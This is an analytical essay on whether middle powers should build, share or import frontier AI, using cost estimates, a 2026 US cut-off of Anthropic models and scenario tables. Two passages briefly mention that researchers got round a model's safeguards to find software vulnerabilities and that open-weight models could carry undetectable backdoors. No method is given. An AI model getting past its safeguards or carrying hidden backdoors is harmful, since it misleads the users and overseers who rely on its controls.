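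An indebted government may struggle to afford even good insurance. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues that high public debt leaves many developing countries little room for AI industrial policy. The full cost of such policy to the budget is also often poorly measured. He recommends that these countries improve governance and business conditions so that companies can use existing AI. His argument is strong for heavily indebted countries but weak for richer middle powers, such as the United Arab Emirates.

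Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also rejects trying to match the United States or China, but it wants middle powers to own much more than a fallback. They would need enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Under its proposal, Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share large training runs, compute and testing, and concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Buyers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

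Brookings estimates that this programme would take several hundred billion dollars over several years to cover energy, semiconductors, deployment and models. It acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funding is only tens of billions. Giving up on the frontier is therefore not always cheaper, since the programme would cost far more than a single laboratory.

Brookings proposes narrowing the gap with binding public orders that companies could borrow against. Public authorities in the European Union already buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. Redirecting some of that spending would require less new money, although governments might pay more or get worse products than they would from American suppliers.

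### What middle powers can offer in return

Countries need bargaining strength to get favourable access terms. Song and colleagues advise them to become indispensable in some part of the AI supply chain, such as energy. They cite Kenya, where Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data-centre project powered by geothermal energy.

A World Bank study, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), suggests that cheap power is seldom enough for energy-rich developing countries to export computing services. In its trade model of 85 countries, production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of compute and sells at world prices. The model then adds the costs of slow network connections and of buyers' distrust of foreign jurisdictions. If a country produces compute 15% more cheaply but distrust adds 20% to the delivered cost, its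 advantage disappears.

Expensive borrowing has a similar effect. When a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan could be the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector.

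Lokshin's results are evidence against energy as a source of leverage for countries that investors and buyers do not trust. They apply less to France or Norway, which can borrow cheaply and have more credible institutions. The model is also about exports, so a country might still have good reason to build compute for its own critical services.

Some middle powers have stronger assets. The Netherlands has ASML, the world leader in the lithography machines used to make advanced chips, and South Korea leads in the memory those chips need. Leicht wants countries to use such positions aggressively in negotiations. Brookings warns that using them to apply pressure would invite a confrontation, and prefers to make the mutual dependence more visible. A threat to stop exports is most credible if a country would carry it out, but doing so would also hurt its own companies.

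Bargains can deepen dependence too. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to proposals that Europe offer American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return for access to frontier models. She expects closer integration with American laboratories to lead to "further capture" of European industry. Her concern is reasonable where a country makes concessions early and the supplier can withdraw later. Access can also come with political conditions. In Song and colleagues' own example, the United Arab Emirates accepted export controls and limits on working with China.

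### The Institute's funding

Critics also question whether the Tony Blair Institute is a disinterested adviser. The New Statesman reported that Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison's foundation had given or pledged the Institute at least £257 million since 2021. Oracle sells cloud services and is a partner in Stargate, so it could profit if governments buy more foreign computing power.

The investigative groups Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former employees, most of them anonymously. According to Agência Pública, one former senior adviser told them that "Oracle and TBI are inseparable" on technology policy. The Institute replies that Ellison is one of many funders. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced".

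The funding is a good reason to check the Institute's recommendations against other evidence, especially its advice to sign long-term agreements with foreign suppliers. Song and colleagues also thank staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their help, and all three companies sell access to AI models. But several of the paper's proposals, including portable data and a legal right to switch suppliers, would go against a dominant supplier's interests.

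Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude that most countries should not try to train frontier models, but they cite the Institute's paper, so their conclusion is not fully independent of it. Epoch AI's cost estimates are better evidence on that question, but they do not show that foreign access will be reliable.

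## When access is cut off: the case for owning a model

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access, with immediate effect, to two frontier models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations for finding and repairing software flaws. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

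### How the restrictions ended

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

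OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction, which delayed a new product rather than stopping one that people were already using, as the order to Anthropic did. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company attributes this to a government request and objects to such a process becoming the default. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that customers needed government clearance. The public got the model on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* (2026).

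Foreign buyers had little precedent to help them plan. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

Friendly relations with the US gave no protection either. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, then lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Leicht thinks the US government was worried about cybersecurity at home, chose export controls because they were quick, and never seriously considered the effect on allies. If he is right, allies' bargaining power would have helped little that week, because officials had not seriously considered how allies might retaliate.

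### What would have helped

The ability to switch models would have helped most. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, so a well-prepared customer could have moved back to one the same evening. Customers whose software automatically adopted the newest model were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check their data rules, customer commitments and testing requirements before they reroute work. These checks take time, so it is better to do them before an emergency.

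A second American supplier would have been useful, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. But OpenAI is subject to the same government, which limited the company's next model two weeks later.

A stored open-weight model would have kept running whatever the US government decided. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what had alarmed the government. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the one working demonstration of an attack. But Anthropic had an interest in showing the order was unnecessary, and the test covered only this incident. No other model matched Mythos's more advanced cyber skills, so organisations that relied on them for defence would have had to do without them.

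Data centres on home soil would have helped no more than a non-interruption clause, because the order applied to users by nationality, wherever they were. A French user would have lost Fable 5 even if it ran in France. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers host data centres for American laboratories in return for guaranteed access. Hosting might still give a laboratory more leverage against its own government, which is part of Forethought's case for it.

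The June cut-off was a mild test because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for many critical services to depend on it. The episode is therefore better evidence that a cut-off can happen than of how much damage a long one would do. In the earlier insurance example, a cheap fallback was worth buying if the yearly chance of a cut-off was above 2%, and a national laboratory only if it was above 40%. The June episode makes it easier to believe that the chance is above 2%, but it comes nowhere near establishing that it is above 40%.

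### The bill for a joint laboratory

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* just after the order to work out what full independence would take. He proposes a laboratory run like a private company and funded mainly by a coalition of governments. The likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to hesitate because of their security ties with the United States. If all went well, the laboratory might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch.

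His rough total is $500 billion over four years, the same as Stargate's headline sum.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in 5–6 gigawatts of data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
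| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power generation | $10 billion |
| Energy | $3 billion |
| Use of foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost $190–228 billion. Leicht's figure is between a third and a half higher because, he explains, inexperienced builders would pay more, particularly when chips are already scarce.

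Other budget lines are less convincing. At Epoch AI's running cost of $0.9 billion per gigawatt per year, the $3 billion for energy would last seven or eight months at full capacity, although the data centres would open in stages. The staff budget looks generous. It includes $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but the salaries Leicht suggests, $5–8 million a year, come to less than $5 billion. Another $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff works out at $3.3 million per person per year. These discrepancies are small compared with the cost of the data centres, and Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

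The cost depends mostly on how much compute the laboratory needs. Leicht assumes it would need as much as one major American laboratory has scheduled, because it would serve fewer users but might do more research. His estimate of $125 billion a year is far above the $1–3 billion estimated earlier for a laboratory training models of roughly 2026 size, because he is pricing an attempt to match the leaders several years from now and includes the purchase of data centres that the smaller laboratory would rent.

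The coalition could find the money, since $125 billion a year is about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $25 trillion. Leicht compares the total to special debt packages that Germany has taken on alone. Governments would also own the company and could later sell shares, as they did with Airbus. However, in a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expected each six months of delay to add about $100 billion, which would bring the total close to $600 billion by the end of the year.

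Sharing the work makes economic sense. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries can split the fixed cost of training and each pay for the inference they use. The essay also points to computing capacity that governments already plan to build, including five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each. Together, the gigafactories would supply about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan, so pooling existing projects would not be enough.

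Leicht accepts that a broad group of allies could afford the project, but he predicts that "none of this will happen" for political reasons. A finance ministry would have to fund a speculative venture with no clear customers, and the United States could tempt members to leave by offering them data centres or exemptions from export controls. Public support could also fade as AI became less popular.

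### Dependence on American chips

A joint laboratory would still need chips designed in the United States. Washington could restrict those too, which would make a model hardest to build for the countries that most needed their own. Leicht doubts that an administration worried enough to withhold Fable 5 would keep exporting the hardware to build an equivalent.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chip sales, the coalition would withhold the lithography machines and materials that American chip companies need, along with memory if South Korea joined. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the exports to continue. Leicht himself calls the shield highly risky, because the coalition would be using its best bargaining assets on a single project. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce,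 is more doubtful about such threats. It argues that they work only if a country can endure American retaliation, in trade or defence as well as technology.

Dependence on American software is a further weakness. Frontier laboratories rely on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, and the best are American. Leicht's $3 billion would buy access for the first 18 months, until the project could use its own agents. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models.

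Ownership would still change the kind of risk a country faces, because no foreign government could switch off a finished model running on the coalition's own machines. But a laboratory needs new chips every year to stay at the frontier, so a long embargo would gradually cause it to fall behind.

### Whether a cheaper model would be enough

A country could instead support a fast follower or store an open-weight model. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. If the same lag held, anyone could download a model with cyber skills like Fable 5's by around the start of 2027.

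In late October Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Other countries can now run a large model themselves without relying on a Chinese developer. European developers have generally been 6–12 months behind the frontier, and the size of Large 4 does not show that Mistral has closed that gap, because size is a poor guide to capability.

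Leicht thinks building a follower, a model some months behind the frontier, is the wrong response to the risk of losing access. If the United States closes access and the best systems decide economic or military contests, a follower is too weak. If access stays open, a country can import better models and doesn't need its own. He adds that closing access would make it harder to build a follower, because developers could no longer train on the leading models' outputs or even observe what those models can do.

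This dilemma leaves out disruptions like the one in June, when customers lost only the newest models and only for a time. Ordinary services, such as translation or searching government files, could have continued on older models. A follower can also be useful while access is open. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a better alternative gives middle powers more leverage and weakens American companies' pricing power. Leicht accepts that followers reduce American leverage a little, and he sees their value for privacy, since an organisation can adapt its own copy without sharing confidential data with a foreign company.

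These are good reasons to run a model domestically, but a downloaded model offers most of the same benefits as one built at home. The case for paying a domestic developer depends on whether good open-weight models will keep appearing. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives reasons to doubt that they will. Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark partly on safety grounds. Chinese models could also contain backdoors, which researchers cannot yet reliably detect. A stored copy would survive the end of open releases, but it would fall further behind newer models every month.

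A follower is therefore a second backup, in case the supply of open-weight models also fails. If one cost what MiniMax and Z.ai spent in 2025, hundreds of millions of dollars a year, several allies could share the cost fairly easily. Leicht supports encouraging followers through ordinary economic policy, but not as a substitute for the moonshot.

How often his worst case arises may depend on what AI is used for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a world where AI matters mainly for military power from one where it matters mainly for economic growth. A great power can keep its best systems to itself in the first world, but in the second it gains from a lead only by spreading the technology through its economy and ideally to allies. A long and complete cut-off would then hurt the United States economically too.

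### The steel analogy

*Against Comparative Advantage* also questions the advice that middle powers should stick to what they already do well. When South Korea planned a steel industry, the World Bank gave it the same advice, arguing in 1969 that the country's comparative advantage, meaning what it could produce relatively efficiently, lay in machinery. South Korea lacked iron ore, its home market was small, and neighboring Japan had the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan to the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO).

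South Korea built the mill anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO "the world's most efficient producer of steel", and by 1985 its costs were below those of its Japanese rival, Nippon Steel. The Bank later acknowledged that it had not expected South Korea to change its comparative advantage. The essay concludes that countries can create new strengths through investment, and that middle powers should not treat their current weakness in AI as permanent.

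The analogy is a fair warning against judging an industry only by what a country has today, but it is a weaker guide to frontier AI, where products become outdated much faster. A steel mill can sell much the same product for decades, while Leicht expects a new frontier model to keep its advantage for about three months. POSCO also had technical help from Japanese steelmakers, whereas American laboratories are trying to stop rivals from copying their methods. Finally, a government cannot estimate how often such bets fail from a single success.

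The essay recommends keeping access to American models as the priority rather than racing to the frontier. State-backed national laboratories would extend what open models can do and provide an always-on fallback. The comparison with steel fits this plan better than it fits a race, because POSCO could compete on cost without making a unique product. An AI developer behind the frontier might do the same if it had low costs and loyal domestic customers, although Chinese developers already give away strong models.

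### Four possible futures

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) is a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. It argues that the right strategy depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Together these produce four scenarios. The study defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap, and the other names fit the remaining combinations as shown in the table. The last column applies the costs and risks discussed above.

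| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Own or import? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Import or download. A national model is affordable but adds little. |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Import or download, and spend on adoption. Replace the stored fallback often. |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for access. A joint laboratory has its best chance of catching up. |
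| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A frontier model is most valuable here, and hardest to build. Use supply-chain leverage and keep a fallback for ordinary services. |

Ownership looks most promising under Tiered Access, because slow progress at the frontier gives a coalition time to catch up and keeps the price from rising too fast. In Chokepoint World, the United States would have the motive and the means to restrict its best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some countries' best option there may be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider such positions valuable in almost every scenario. Leicht agrees that leverage is the better first choice, but thinks that only owning a frontier model would give certainty if leverage failed.

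Governments do not know which of these scenarios they will face, and delay affects the options differently. The fallback gets cheaper to build as training becomes more efficient, and a country can replace it whenever a better open-weight model appears. The joint laboratory gets more expensive with delay, so a coalition that waits for proof that it needs one might no longer be able to afford it or get enough chips.
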